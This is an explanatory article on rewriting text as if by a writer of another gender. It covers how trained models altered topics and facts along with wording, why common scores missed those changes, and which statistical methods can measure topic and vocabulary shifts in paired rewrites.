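A model can also make the round trip perfectly by copying its input both times, and without a further restriction it soon did mostly that. Subramanian and colleagues therefore reduced the detail in the encoder's output. The encoder produces one vector per word, and a pooling step merges each group of w neighbouring vectors into one by keeping the largest number in each position. With a pooling width w of 1, nothing is merged, and the decoder can easily copy or replace individual words. If w is the length of the whole text,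 the decoder receives a single vector, which makes it easier to change the attribute but loses content. They used a width of 5. The width controls how much detail reaches the decoder, but pooling doesn't distinguish details of style from details of subject.

### The beard and the Viking, step by step

"Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking" has ten words. If the model treats each word as one unit (it splits rarer words into pieces), the encoder produces ten vectors. Pooling reduces them to two, one for "Gotta say that beard makes" and another for "you look like a Viking", so "beard" no longer has its own vector.

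The decoder starts from the "female" embedding and writes one word at a time, using the two pooled vectors and the words it has already written. "Gotta say that" is common enough under either label to be kept. For the noun that comes next, the blurred vector probably indicates something about a person's looks, but not exactly what. Posts labelled "female" presumably mention hair more often than beards, so the embedding raises the probability of "hair". It does the same for "Mermaid" after "look like a", and "Mermaid" also fits with "hair" earlier in the sentence. Nobody published the model's probabilities for this sentence, so this account is an inference from the model's design.

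The trained model always writes the word it assigns the highest probability. If "hair" had a probability of 40% and "beard" 35%, it would write "hair" every time. A slight difference between men's and women's posts can therefore become a fixed rule in the rewrites, which exaggerates the difference even without a classifier in the loss.

### Why the subject changes with the gender

All three methods depend on counts of what appears under each label. Both "cute" and "manicure" may be more common in women's reviews. Replacing "nice" with "cute" often leaves the events in a review unchanged, while replacing "haircut" with "manicure" changes them, but the labels don't record this difference. If the training data included a man's and a woman's descriptions of the same haircut, the word "haircut" would appear in both, and the model could learn that it has nothing to do with gender. Without such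 pairs, any word that predicts gender in the training texts counts as part of the attribute. This follows the data-driven definition of style that Jin and colleagues describe.

Constraints such as the similarity threshold, the reconstruction loss and the round trip limit how much a rewrite changes, but they don't specifically protect the subject matter. Reddy and Knight suggested looking for approximate pairs on Twitter, where two posts that link to the same web page may make a similar point.

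*Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers learn style or content by training them to tell two Bible translations apart. A classifier trained on different passages from each translation was 94.9% accurate when content still indicated the translation, but only 55.3% accurate, close to guessing, when the test used the same passages from both. A classifier trained on the same passages from both translations scored between 86% and 89% on every version of the test. On the test with shared passages, accuracy was 75.5% when 40% of the training passages were shared and 86.7% when 80% were.

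Men and women review many of the same restaurants, so a gender classifier does not face the worst of these cases, though filters like the 0.7 cut-off bring it closer. Two Bible translations also differ consistently in phrasing, while men and women differ only slightly on average. A gender classifier that ignored content would therefore have much less evidence to use than one that told the translations apart.

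Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, express the problem as a difference between two probabilities. Here a is the attribute, x the text, and z the hidden circumstances behind it, such as the kind of business under review:

p(x | a) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) · p(z | a)

p(x | do(a)) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) · p(z)

The first formula describes the texts that people with attribute a actually write, including their usual subjects. The second sets the attribute to a but draws the circumstances, such as the subject, from all writers. Suppose nail salon reviews make up 6% of women's reviews and 0.6% of men's, and half of them mention a manicure, whoever writes them. Under the first formula, 3% of "female" texts and 0.3% of "male" ones mention a manicure. Under the second, with equal numbers of men and women, the figure is 1.65% for both.

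The second formula assumes that the circumstances influence the attribute. This makes sense for sentiment, since a bad restaurant causes bad reviews, but less sense for gender, since reviewing a nail salon doesn't determine the reviewer's gender. Gender may instead influence where people go, in which case a man who had lived his life as a woman might have written about a manicure. Causal analysis alone therefore doesn't settle whether a rewrite should keep the topic. It should, because the task is to rewrite an existing message. Hu and Li's rewriting procedure fits this task because it infers z from the original text and keeps it while changing a, but this preserves the topic only if z captures it.

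### Giving the instruction in words

Large language models can do the same task without this training. The user supplies the text and specifies the new gender in the instruction, for example by asking for a version by a woman. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, a 2026 study of persona-based writing, used a prompt that assigns the model a gender, an occupation in India and a personality, then calls for a new text reflecting the persona's "thoughts, emotions, and worldview". That request covers much more than phrasing, but a rewriting prompt can be limited to phrasing.

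A large model most likely gets its idea of a woman's writing from its training text. That text includes posts by people who mention their gender, so the model can learn the correlations between gender and topic there too. It also includes novels, advertisements and articles about how women supposedly talk. The Yelp models learned mainly from what reviewers wrote, while a large model can also learn stereotypes directly from people who repeat them.

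Developers could describe the desired style explicitly, or name a demographic group and let the model infer the style. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) cites a finding that naming the group matched its writing better than an explicit style guide did. A closer match is not necessarily a better rewrite, since it could come partly from the group's usual topics.

Prompting does remove one limitation, because a large model has seen many examples of paraphrase and summary. It can learn from these texts, which have nothing to do with gender, how to reword a message without changing its meaning. The user can also tell the model not to change the topic, an instruction the earlier models had no input for.

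## What did trained rewriting models change, and what did their scores show?

Trained rewriting models changed writers' spouses, meals and opinions along with their wording. The standard scores often missed these changes and sometimes rewarded them.

### What the rewrites look like

Subramanian and colleagues, Prabhumoye and colleagues, and Liu, Fu and colleagues all published sample rewrites from their models. The model that Liu, Fu and colleagues describe in *Revision in Continuous Space* (2019) turns a sentence into a vector, adjusts the vector in small steps until a predictor labels it as the requested gender, and turns the result back into words. They ran it at three settings, from one that keeps the most content to one that pushes hardest for the new gender.

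| New writer | Original | Rewrite | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | "my wife and i always enjoy coming here for dinner" | "my husband and i always stop by here for lunch" | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Man | "me n my husband just gorge on these freaking amazing donuts" | "she loves the new york style pizza" | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Woman | "my wife ordered country fried steak and eggs" | "my husband ordered the chicken salad and the fries" | Prabhumoye and colleagues |
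| Man | "we went here for my fiance's birthday" | "went here for my wife's birthday" | Liu and colleagues |
| Woman | "good drinks and prices and unique decoration" | "the drinks are good, and the decor is cute" | Liu and colleagues |

Five of the sample inputs mention the writer's husband, wife or fiancé, and in all five the team's own model changed the partner's gender. Like Reddy and Knight's swap of "wife" for "husband", this alters a fact about the writer and assumes that the new writer is heterosexual. The birthday rewrite turns an engaged couple into a married one as well. (When Liu and colleagues retrained Prabhumoye and colleagues' model for comparison, it wrote "my wife's anniversaire", with the French word for "birthday" left over from the translation step.)

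The food changes are harder to interpret. Replacing steak with chicken salad for a woman fits a stereotype, but replacing dinner with lunch has no obvious connection with gender. The first review also recommended India Garden, presumably the restaurant, but the rewrite recommended a veggie burrito. When rewriting for a man, Prabhumoye and colleagues' model changed a husband who had ordered a salad into a wife who ordered macaroni cheese and a salad. Some of these changes may be ordinary errors in preserving details.

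"The decor is cute" is closer to a vocabulary shift, because the sentence is still about the decoration. But changing "unique" to "cute" changes the judgement, and the rewrite leaves out the prices. This rewrite came from the setting that pushes hardest for the new gender. The rewrites from the other two settings don't mention the decoration, and one of them describes the drinks as "unique" instead.

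A rewrite can also reverse the writer's advice. One woman suggested getting a croissant at breakfast. Liu and colleagues' model, at its middle setting, rewrote this for a man as "don't come here if you want a breakfast sandwich". The setting meant to preserve the most content also replaced the croissant with a sandwich, while the setting that emphasized gender most kept the croissant.

Subramanian and colleagues give the example that best preserves the original subject, a rewritten social media post. A woman wrote "Awww he's so gorgeous can't wait for a cuddle", and the "male" version began "Bro he's so f***ing dope" but kept the part about looking forward to the cuddle. The model changed only the wording, though the new wording is a caricature of how men talk.

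Together, the three teams published gender rewrites of fewer than 20 inputs. Researchers usually choose such examples by hand, so the examples show what kinds of change occur but not how often.

### Words tied to each gender

Subramanian and colleagues also listed words that one version of their model had linked to each gender. In that version, the decoder adds a number, called a bias, to each word's score before choosing the next word, and each word has a separate bias for each gender. The 20 examples for men include "ammo", "plumber", "contractor", "hvac", "automotive" and "transmission". The 20 for women include "manicure", "bridal", "pregnancy", "mattresses" and "sephora", a chain of cosmetics shops. The male list also includes "wife", and the female list includes "hubby", "husbands" and "boyfriends".

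Nearly all of these words name a subject, a person or a service. "Cutest" is one of the few that mainly reflect phrasing, and it is also on the model's list for positive reviews. "Incompetence" is on both the male and negative lists. These two words are slight evidence that asking the model to rewrite a review for another gender could also change how favourable the review is.

The lists reflect the training data better than they reflect the rewrites. A word with a large bias can still be very unlikely to appear. If a bias makes "ammo" ten times as likely where its chance was one in a million, the new chance is only one in 100,000. Apart from words for partners, none of the 40 words appears in the published gender rewrites. Setting the gender with the biases also worked less well than using the attribute embedding, the learned vector that normally sets it, and combining the two did not improve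 the results.

Subramanian and colleagues say they kept only restaurant reviews, but their examples mention transmissions and eyelashes, so some reviews of other businesses probably remained in the data.

### When people do the rewriting

People who have to signal a gender also add facts. Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite lines of conversation so that most people would guess that the speaker was a man, or a woman. For the "male" version of "I am a Chef", one worker made the speaker a "chef and nfl player" and was "certain" that others would guess correctly. Another worker changed a speaker's name from Zachery to Tina and was only "pretty sure" that others would guess correctly.

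These workers followed their instructions, which required a clear gender but not the same content. However, Dinan and colleagues measured their classifier's 78% accuracy on 767 such lines, so the figure partly reflects how well the classifier recognises names and football players.

### Replies with a chosen gender

Two other systems write replies in a conversation instead of rewriting a text. They have no original message to preserve, but like the rewriting models, they can signal a gender in different ways.

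Dinan and colleagues used their classifier to label 250,000 Reddit comments, then trained a model to write replies with a chosen label. They generated replies to 1,000 lines of conversation at each setting and counted explicit gender words, such as "she" or "brother". The table gives their totals, divided into masculine and feminine words using their published percentages. The last two rows are for comparison, and their setting concerns the person being discussed.

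| Setting | All gender words | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female speaker | 227 | 116 | 111 |
| Male speaker | 402 | 288 | 114 |
| About a woman | 1,151 | 227 | 924 |
| About a man | 800 | 733 | 67 |

Changing the speaker from female to male left the number of feminine words almost the same but multiplied the number of masculine words by about 2.5. The "female" replies had about as many masculine words as feminine ones, which Dinan and colleagues attribute to the classifier's training data. In one set of conversations, fewer than half of the gender words in women's lines were feminine, and in film subtitles a third were. They compare this to the Bechdel test, which a film passes if it has two women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

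These counts don't measure topic shifts, because words like "manicure" and "football" are not on the lists. The sample replies don't show whether the setting shifted the topic either, because they respond to different messages and might have differed even with the same setting. The model answered someone who had four dachshunds with "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" under the "female" setting, and told a mechanic "You can do it bro!" under the "male" setting.

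The second system, described in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2023), writes Chinese replies with a chosen gender style, emotion and form (question or statement). In the paper's main example, someone feels guilty about seeing little of their family, and the system is set to write a frightened male reply. It wrote, in translation, "But I am afraid that my wife and children will worry about me." As in the restaurant reviews, the system added a wife when writing as a man. Human judges also found male-style replies that mentioned a soldier and female-style replies that mentioned a "babycarer", and treated them as errors because people of any gender can do either job.

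### Sports, shopping, children and tools

Sports, shopping, children and tools are common examples of stereotyped subjects, though the published evidence on the writer's gender supports some better than others. None of the four appears in the sample gender rewrites from Prabhumoye and colleagues or from Liu and colleagues. The table covers the other three sources.

| Source | Sports | Shopping | Children | Tools |
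|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | Only "barre", an exercise class, for women | "Sephora" and "mattresses" for women | "Pregnancy" for women, but no children | Trades and car parts for men, but no tools |
| Dinan and colleagues | American football for men, added by crowdworkers | None | None | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | None | "Babycarer" for women, but also "my wife and children" for a man | None |

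The entries for Subramanian and colleagues come from their word lists, not from rewrites. These models' published gender rewrites mostly involve partners and food, and none shifts a text towards sport, shopping or tools. There are too few samples to conclude that the models never do this.

### What the gender scores mean

Subramanian and colleagues' model scored 59.1% on gender according to an attribute classifier, and Prabhumoye and colleagues' scored 57.0%, but the two figures measure different things.

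Subramanian and colleagues appear to average accuracy over requests for both genders, including the one the review already had. They state this only for self-BLEU, but the 50% accuracy they report for copying the input implies it for accuracy too. If the classifier labels a share p of the original reviews correctly, a copy satisfies p of the requests to keep the gender and 1 − p of the requests to change it, so the average is 50% for any p.

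The same averaging makes it possible to work out how much the request mattered. Let f be the share of rewrites labelled "female" when the request was for a woman, and m the share labelled "female" when it was for a man:

accuracy = (f + 1 − m) / 2, so f − m = 2 × 0.591 − 1 = 0.182

Asking the model to write as a woman rather than a man therefore raised the share of rewrites labelled "female" by about 18 percentage points. The same calculation for sentiment, where accuracy was 87.4%, gives 75 points. Reddy and Knight's classifier, which was right about 75% of the time, would label real women's reviews "female" about 50 points more often than men's if it were equally accurate on both. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but a model can replace words such as "wife" and "doughnuts" and still have only a modest average effect on the gender score.

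Changing more of the text did not increase the effect on the gender classifier. When Subramanian and colleagues trained their model to control sentiment and restaurant type as well as gender, gender accuracy was 59.0%, but self-BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text, fell from 47.0 to 37.4. A baseline model scored 58.5% with a self-BLEU of 23.3.

Prabhumoye and colleagues counted only rewrites requested for the opposite gender. Their model scored 57.0%, well above the 18% or so that copying the input should score, since their classifier was 82% accurate on real text. Their baseline, the model by Shen and colleagues, scored higher still, at 60.4%. The baseline did better than their model at rewriting men's sentences for women (64.8% to 54.6%) but worse at rewriting women's sentences for men (56.1% to 59.5%).

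The baseline scored higher but was not better at rewriting. It changed a woman's warning to "save yourself the huge headaches" into "the sauces are excellent" when rewriting it for a male writer. The classifier only predicted the writer's gender, so a rewrite could score well without keeping the original message.

Liu and colleagues used the same data and also counted only requests for the opposite gender. Copying scored 21.9%, and their three settings scored between 70.6% and 79.9%. Their classifier was 83.1% accurate on real sentences, so it recognised the requested gender at the strongest setting almost as often as the real writer's gender. But the real sentences had passed the 0.7 filter, so matching them doesn't mean matching how people usually write.

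### When the classifier also supplies the labels

Zhang and colleagues used one gender classifier both to label their training data and to score the finished system. If that classifier treats "soldier" as male, the system can learn the association from the labels and then score higher for using it.

Their system matched the requested gender style 95.9% of the time according to the classifier, and 88% according to two human judges who read replies to 100 conversations. A version with no gender control scored 68.5% with the classifier and 80% with the judges. Adding control therefore raised the match rate by 27 points according to the classifier but only 8 according to the judges. The version without control could match so often because each request was for the style of the real reply, which the conversation often suggested.

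Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 conversations to cover a range of emotions, so the two gains come from different samples and the gap between them is only approximate. They mention the stereotyped jobs when explaining the lower human score but don't report how many such errors there were. Still, the judges marked as errors some cues that a classifier can reward.

Accuracy can also rise as a model invents more. Subramanian and colleagues show this for sentiment by comparing versions of their model saved at different stages of training. The input was a complaint about bad food and terrible service on two visits. The version with 78.7% accuracy and a self-BLEU of 73.8 mostly swapped the negative words for positive ones. The version with 96.8% accuracy and a self-BLEU of 13.1 added the phrase "best chinese food in town", although the reviewer had not mentioned Chinese food.

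### What the content scores miss

As the beard example showed, self-BLEU doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. In the review by the man who dined with his wife, changing only "wife" to "husband" gives a score of about 85, and so does changing it to "missus", which means the same thing as "wife". The model's own rewrite scores about 24, and "stop by" lowers that score as much as "husband" does.

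The average of 47.0 for gender may also overstate how well the model did, because it includes rewrites for the gender the review already had. Those probably stayed closer to the original than rewrites for the other gender did.

Liu and colleagues added a measure closer to subject matter, the percentage of the original's nouns that reappear in the rewrite. They argue that almost all nouns are content, which a change of style should preserve.

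| Model | Requested gender, by classifier | Nouns kept |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 21.9% | 100% |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues, retrained | 60.3% | 35.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, most content | 70.6% | 69.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, middle setting | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, strongest gender | 79.9% | 53.8% |

Even the most conservative setting lost three in ten nouns. Moving from that setting to the strongest one raised the gender score by 9 points but lowered the share of nouns kept by 16 points. The noun measure penalises a harmless change from "place" to "spot" as much as one from "wife" to "husband". It also doesn't count additions, so a rewrite that kept every noun and added a mention of a manicure would score 100%.

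Fluency scores can favour bland text. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the words more easily, and treated lower scores as better. The original sentences scored 183 and their model's rewrites scored between 79 and 98, so the rewrites did better than the reviewers' own sentences. This may be partly because the model removed specifics. One reviewer had complained that the food wasn't outstanding enough to justify the price, and in two of the three settings the model reduced this to "the food wasn't anything special".

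Human judges could catch such losses, but only if researchers asked about them. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that automatic measures did not capture meaning well, so they had people compare their model's gender rewrites with the baseline's. The judges preferred their model 43% of the time and the baseline 15%. They had no preference in 41% of cases, which could mean that both rewrites were good or that both were bad. The judges could ignore changes of food, so the steak that became a chicken salad may not have counted against the model. Nobody asked them whether a rewrite was stereotyped. Subramanian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report human ratings for sentiment, but not for gender.

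### Similar scores in 2026

Mankarious and Zirikly (2026) used similar scoring in *Style Transfer as Bias Mitigation*, where they rewrote Arabic social media posts by men as if women had written them. They wanted more female examples for mental health research because men outnumbered women by about three to one in their data.

The researchers built five sets of posts, each with 2,265 pairs, and trained a separate model on 90% of each set, keeping the rest for validation and testing. Men wrote the original posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the "female" versions. In one set, only the grammar changed. Arabic adjectives agree with the speaker's gender, so a man who is tense writes "muttawattir" and a woman "muttawattirah". In the other four sets, the posts became more emphatic, personal, polite or emotional. For example, "a little tiring" became "very tiring and exhausting", and "this decision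 is wrong" became "this decision may be wrong".

In this case, Mankarious and Zirikly specified the stereotypes themselves. They acknowledge that their categories are not universally valid and may seem to reinforce associations between women and politeness or emotion, but say they adopted them to simplify the task. They also argue that training without a pretrained language model reduces the risk of importing outside biases, but their models learned what women's writing sounds like from GPT-4o's rewrites.

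The main evidence that the rewrites preserve meaning is BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using vectors that reflect context. The five models scored between 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The model that changes only grammar scored 0.949, and the one that intensifies emotion scored 0.930. The score therefore barely distinguishes a necessary change of grammatical ending from a change in how distressed the writer sounds, which could matter a great deal in mental health data. BERTScore can also be high for unrelated sentences, and the paper doesn't report scores for such sentences for comparison.

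ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, was below 0.07 for all five models. Mankarious and Zirikly interpret this as deliberate variation in wording. But the grammar-only model scored 0.06 on ROUGE for single words and 57 out of 100 on BLEU, and BLEU can hardly be that high unless the texts share more than half their words. The ROUGE scores may be so low because some common ROUGE programs discard letters outside the Latin alphabet, which would produce scores near zero for almost any Arabic text.

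The researchers checked the gender of the output by asking a large language model to label it male or female. They call the results "promising" but give no figure. Even a high figure would be hard to interpret, since it would come from one language model rating how well the rewrites matched another model's version of a woman's voice.

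## How is a shift in topics and vocabulary measured?

Paired rewrites are two versions of the same input, produced by requests that differ only in the writer's gender. They show more about what a rewriter changed than classifier accuracy and word overlap, which show little. Because both versions start from the same message, a consistent difference between them comes from the requested gender and not from differences in what men and women write about.

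### Three rewrites of each input

A researcher has the model rewrite each text in a set for a female writer, for a male writer, and with no gender named. The three instructions should otherwise be identical. Comparing the gendered rewrites with the neutral one separates the effect of gender from the effect of rewriting, since models change wording whatever the request. For instance, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when Gemini merely rephrased texts by Democrats and Republicans, one category of words became less than half as common in both groups' texts.

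The neutral rewrite also shows which gendered version changed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) counted "agentic" sentences, which present a person as capable and in charge, in essays that a language model wrote about men and women. With a neutral prompt, such sentences made up 61% of the essays about men and 59% of those about women. With a deliberately biased prompt, the figures were about 63% and 29%. Nearly all of this 34-point gap came from the essays about women, which would not be clear without the neutral figures. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, by contrast, male and female personas moved the bias score in opposite directions from the neutral baseline.

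A model asked for a neutral rewrite, with no gender given for the writer, may still assume one. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), a study of how language models imitate groups of people, points out that English speakers and language models often take "person" to mean a man. If the male rewrites closely match the neutral ones, the model may have assumed a male writer for both.

The original writer's gender also affects the measured shift. A man's post may need no changes to suit a male writer, so if men wrote all the inputs, only the female rewrites would seem to change. Using equal numbers of texts by men and women, and reporting the results for each group separately, avoids this.

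### Sorting the changes

Suppose a customer wrote, "Nice place. I got a haircut here before my sister's wedding and the staff were quick." The neutral rewrite keeps all of these details. Suppose the female rewrite is "Such a cute place! I got a manicure here before my sister's wedding and my husband loved it," and the male one is "Solid place. I got a haircut here before my sister's wedding and the staff were quick."

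| Detail | Neutral | Female | Male | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the place | "nice" | "cute" | "solid" | Vocabulary shift |
| Service | haircut | manicure | haircut | Topic shift |
| Speed of the staff | quick | missing | quick | Topic shift |
| Writer's partner | none | "my husband" | none | Explicit gender word |

"Sister" is a gendered word, but it appears in every version, so it doesn't count as a change. The exclamation mark in the rewrite for a female writer is a change of phrasing, and a researcher can count it with the vocabulary shifts.

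Explicit gender words are the easiest to find, because a program can look them up in a list, but the list has to be long enough. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) used nine masculine words, such as "he" and "boys", and nine feminine ones. These don't include "husband" or "wife", so the program would find no gender words in the female rewrite above. Finding a word also doesn't show whether the model added, changed or kept it. *ProText* (2026), which tests how models treat the gender of people mentioned in a text, has two rules that can also be applied to the writer's gender. A model must not introduce a gendered pronoun that the input lacks, or change a gendered noun or pronoun so that it refers to another gender. In *ProText*, misgendering was most frequent with titles such as "Mrs." and family terms such as "husband", so the list should include these.

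One can separate the remaining changes by asking whether the old and new words could describe the same event. Changing "haircut" to "trim" is a vocabulary shift because both words could describe the same event, while changing "haircut" to "manicure" is a topic shift. It helps to mark changes of opinion separately, such as "unique" decor becoming "cute". To avoid counting a swap of "wife" for "husband" twice, one can count it only as an explicit gender word and note in the results that such swaps also change facts.

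Dhamala and colleagues also score words that suggest a gender indirectly. This second score compares each word's vector with the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Words such as "manicure" and "cute" probably lean towards "she", so the score can show that a text's vocabulary became more associated with women, but not whether its topic changed.

### Finding the words that differ

Sorting by hand works for a few hundred pairs. With thousands, a researcher can first find the words whose frequency depends on the requested gender and sort only those.

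Simple comparisons of word frequency pick out the wrong words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate. When they subtracted one party's rate for each word from the other's, very common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest, and when they divided the odds, rare words did. For example, the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby". Discarding common words in advance is a poor remedy because it would remove "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. In a study of gender-conditioned rewriting, it would also remove "I" and "my".

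Their solution adds an imaginary sample of ordinary text, called an informative prior, to both sides before comparing them. This pulls each word's estimate towards no difference, and the pull is strongest for words with little evidence. Monroe and colleagues based their prior on Senate speech about all topics. For rewrites, the neutral versions or a large collection of similar texts could serve. The difference in log-odds for a word is:

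δ = log[(y_F + a) / (n_F + A − y_F − a)] − log[(y_M + a) / (n_M + A − y_M − a)]

Here y_F and y_M are the word's counts in the female and male rewrites, and n_F and n_M are the total numbers of words in them. The imaginary sample has A words, and the word appears in it a times. The z-score divides δ by its approximate standard error:

z = δ / √[1/(y_F + a) + 1/(y_M + a)]

Suppose "cute" appears 40 times in 10,000 words of female rewrites and 10 times in 10,000 words of male ones. Adding a prior count of 5 in 10,000 words to each gives odds of 45 to 19,955 for the female rewrites and 15 to 19,985 for the male ones. The odds are about three times as high in the female rewrites, and the logarithm of their ratio, δ, is about 1.10. Dividing δ by its standard error, √(1/45 + 1/15) or about 0.30, gives a z of about 3.7, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Without the prior, δ would be 1.39 and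 z 3.9.

The prior matters more for rare words. If "mermaid" appears three times in the female rewrites and never in the male ones, the plain odds ratio is infinite. With a prior count of 1 in 10,000, δ is 1.39, higher than for "cute", but z is only 1.2 because three occurrences are too few to show a pattern.

A high z-score doesn't mean a large difference. With ten times as many rewrites and the same two rates for "cute", z would rise to about 12. Among 5,000 words with no real difference, about 250 could pass the cut-off by chance.

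The formula uses only counts, so the list of words that pass will mix changes in topic with changes in phrasing. Someone still has to read the words in context to tell the two apart. For example, "cute" is a vocabulary shift if it describes a café that the original called "nice", but part of a topic shift if it describes a baby that the model added.

### Repeated words and shared inputs

The z-score is accurate only if every word is an independent draw, but words in real texts cluster. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, show this with the name Matilda in British fiction. Male novelists used it 408 times and female novelists 169 times, or 57 and 20 times per million words. Two standard tests that assume independent words gave a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce such a gap. But the name appeared in only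 5 of 409 texts, and all 408 uses by men came from one of them. A test that resampled whole texts gave a probability of 0.78. Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, also objects to classical significance tests on collections of texts because the words are not a random sample.

Paired rewrites can also be dependent because several come from the same input. Suppose all the uses of "cute" in the invented example come from five posts about kittens, each of which the model rewrote four times for each gender. Every female rewrite contains "cute" twice, which makes 40 uses, and every second male rewrite contains it once, which makes 10. The z-score of 3.7 then depends on only five inputs.

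The usual remedy is to resample by input, using the bootstrap. A program draws inputs at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and includes all the rewrites of each input it draws. It recalculates δ, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap is unreliable when very few inputs contain the word. In the kitten example, nearly every resample would show the same ratio of four to one, so the range would be misleadingly narrow. A permutation test is safer. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, applies such tests to words that differ between two collections. For paired rewrites, the program would randomly swap the "female" and "male" labels within each input and count how often the gap is as large as the real one. Five inputs allow 32 combinations of swaps,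 and two of them give a gap that large, one in each direction. The probability is 2/32, or about 6%, whereas a z-score of 3.7 implies about 1 in 4,500.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much shared inputs affect the standard error in tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 when he accounted for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when he didn't. A standard error three times as large would reduce the z-score of 3.7 to 1.2.

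Miller's calculations also suggest how to divide a budget between new inputs and repeated rewrites. In one worked case, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, a limit that doesn't apply to adding inputs. He also advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, because this changes the behaviour the researcher wants to measure.

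Averaging the results for each input is a simpler alternative to resampling. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to mental health disclosures, used five phrasings of each questionnaire item. For its main tests, it averaged the results within each of 42 symptoms and used those averages as the data.

### Odds ratios for word categories

Single words are often too rare to compare, so researchers group them into categories such as beauty, sport and family. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, uses an odds ratio to compare messages that models wrote for male and female readers. For a category c, it is:

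OR(c) = [(E_M + 1) / (T_M − E_M + 1)] / [(E_F + 1) / (T_F − E_F + 1)]

E is the number of words from that category, and T is the total number from all categories. A ratio above 1 means the category is more prominent in the male texts. The added 1s prevent division by zero. Islam illustrates the formula with the adjective "driven", which appears 25 times among 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 times among 600 in messages for women. These counts give a ratio of 2.93, although the paper prints 2.47.

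The ratio also depends on the other categories. Suppose that male and female rewrites each contain 20 beauty words, but the male ones contain 80 sports words and the female ones 20. The odds ratio for beauty is then 0.26, which makes beauty look strongly female although both sets mention it equally often. Dividing each category's count by the total number of words in the text would avoid this. A category's word list can also miss relevant words, and a list that contains both "manicure" and "gorgeous" mixes topic with vocabulary.

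### Topic models and topic classifiers

A topic model sorts words into clusters, as in the Facebook study, and estimates how much of each text belongs to each cluster. A topic classifier instead assigns labels that the researcher has chosen, such as "food" or "cars". With either tool, the researcher compares the average share of each topic in the female, male and neutral rewrites.

Topic models and classifiers can detect a move from cars to clothes without a word list, but they miss smaller changes, such as a steak becoming a chicken salad, because both are food. Some of a topic model's clusters may reflect style instead of topic, as the slang clusters on Facebook did. A classifier may have learned that "cute" is common in reviews of clothes, and so indicate a topic shift when only the adjective changed.

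Bias measures can have a similar weakness. In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) changed the style of test sentences but kept their meaning, and several bias scores changed. Putting "It's important to acknowledge that:" before a pair of sentences reversed which of two ethnic groups GPT-2 seemed more biased against. When they changed formality, they kept only sentences that all three annotators judged to have the same meaning.

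A researcher can test a topic classifier by changing a word without changing the topic. If the classifier assigns different topics to "nice place for lunch" and "cute place for lunch", the topic shifts it measures are partly changes in vocabulary. The researcher can also make edits that do change the topic, such as "haircut" to "manicure", and the classifier should then assign a different topic.

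### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence summarises the difference between two whole distributions, for example the shares of all topics in the female and male rewrites:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/R) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/R), where R = (P + Q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If female rewrites are 60% about food, 30% about beauty and 10% about cars, and male rewrites are 60%, 10% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.08.

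The result would also be 0.08 if the female rewrites were the ones about cars and the male rewrites the ones about beauty, so the measure can't distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. Opposite changes in different texts can also cancel out. If the model turned half of the food reviews into car reviews and an equal number of car reviews into food reviews, the overall topic shares would stay the same and the divergence would be 0. Random variation alone almost always produces a value above 0. Swapping the labels within pairs, as in the permutation test, shows how large a value to expect by chance.

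### Paired signed-rank tests

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the two rewrites of each input before combining the results. Suppose that the female versions of four inputs have 3 more, 1 more, 2 fewer and 4 more beauty words than the male versions. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring the sign. The positive differences have ranks 3, 1 and 4, which add up to 8, and the negative one has rank 2. If gender made no difference, all 16 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely, and 6 of them give a split at least this uneven, so these four inputs are not good evidence that gender affects the number of beauty words.

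The test takes the pairing of texts into account, and one extreme text can't dominate the result. However, its p-value doesn't measure how common a change is. If a model adds a manicure to 30 of 1,000 female rewrites and to no male ones, the standard version of the test discards the 970 ties and finds overwhelming evidence of a difference. The difference is real, but 97% of the female rewrites had no such change. The test can also miss changes that offset each other, such as when a model adds sport to some men's texts and removes it from others.

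### Language models as judges

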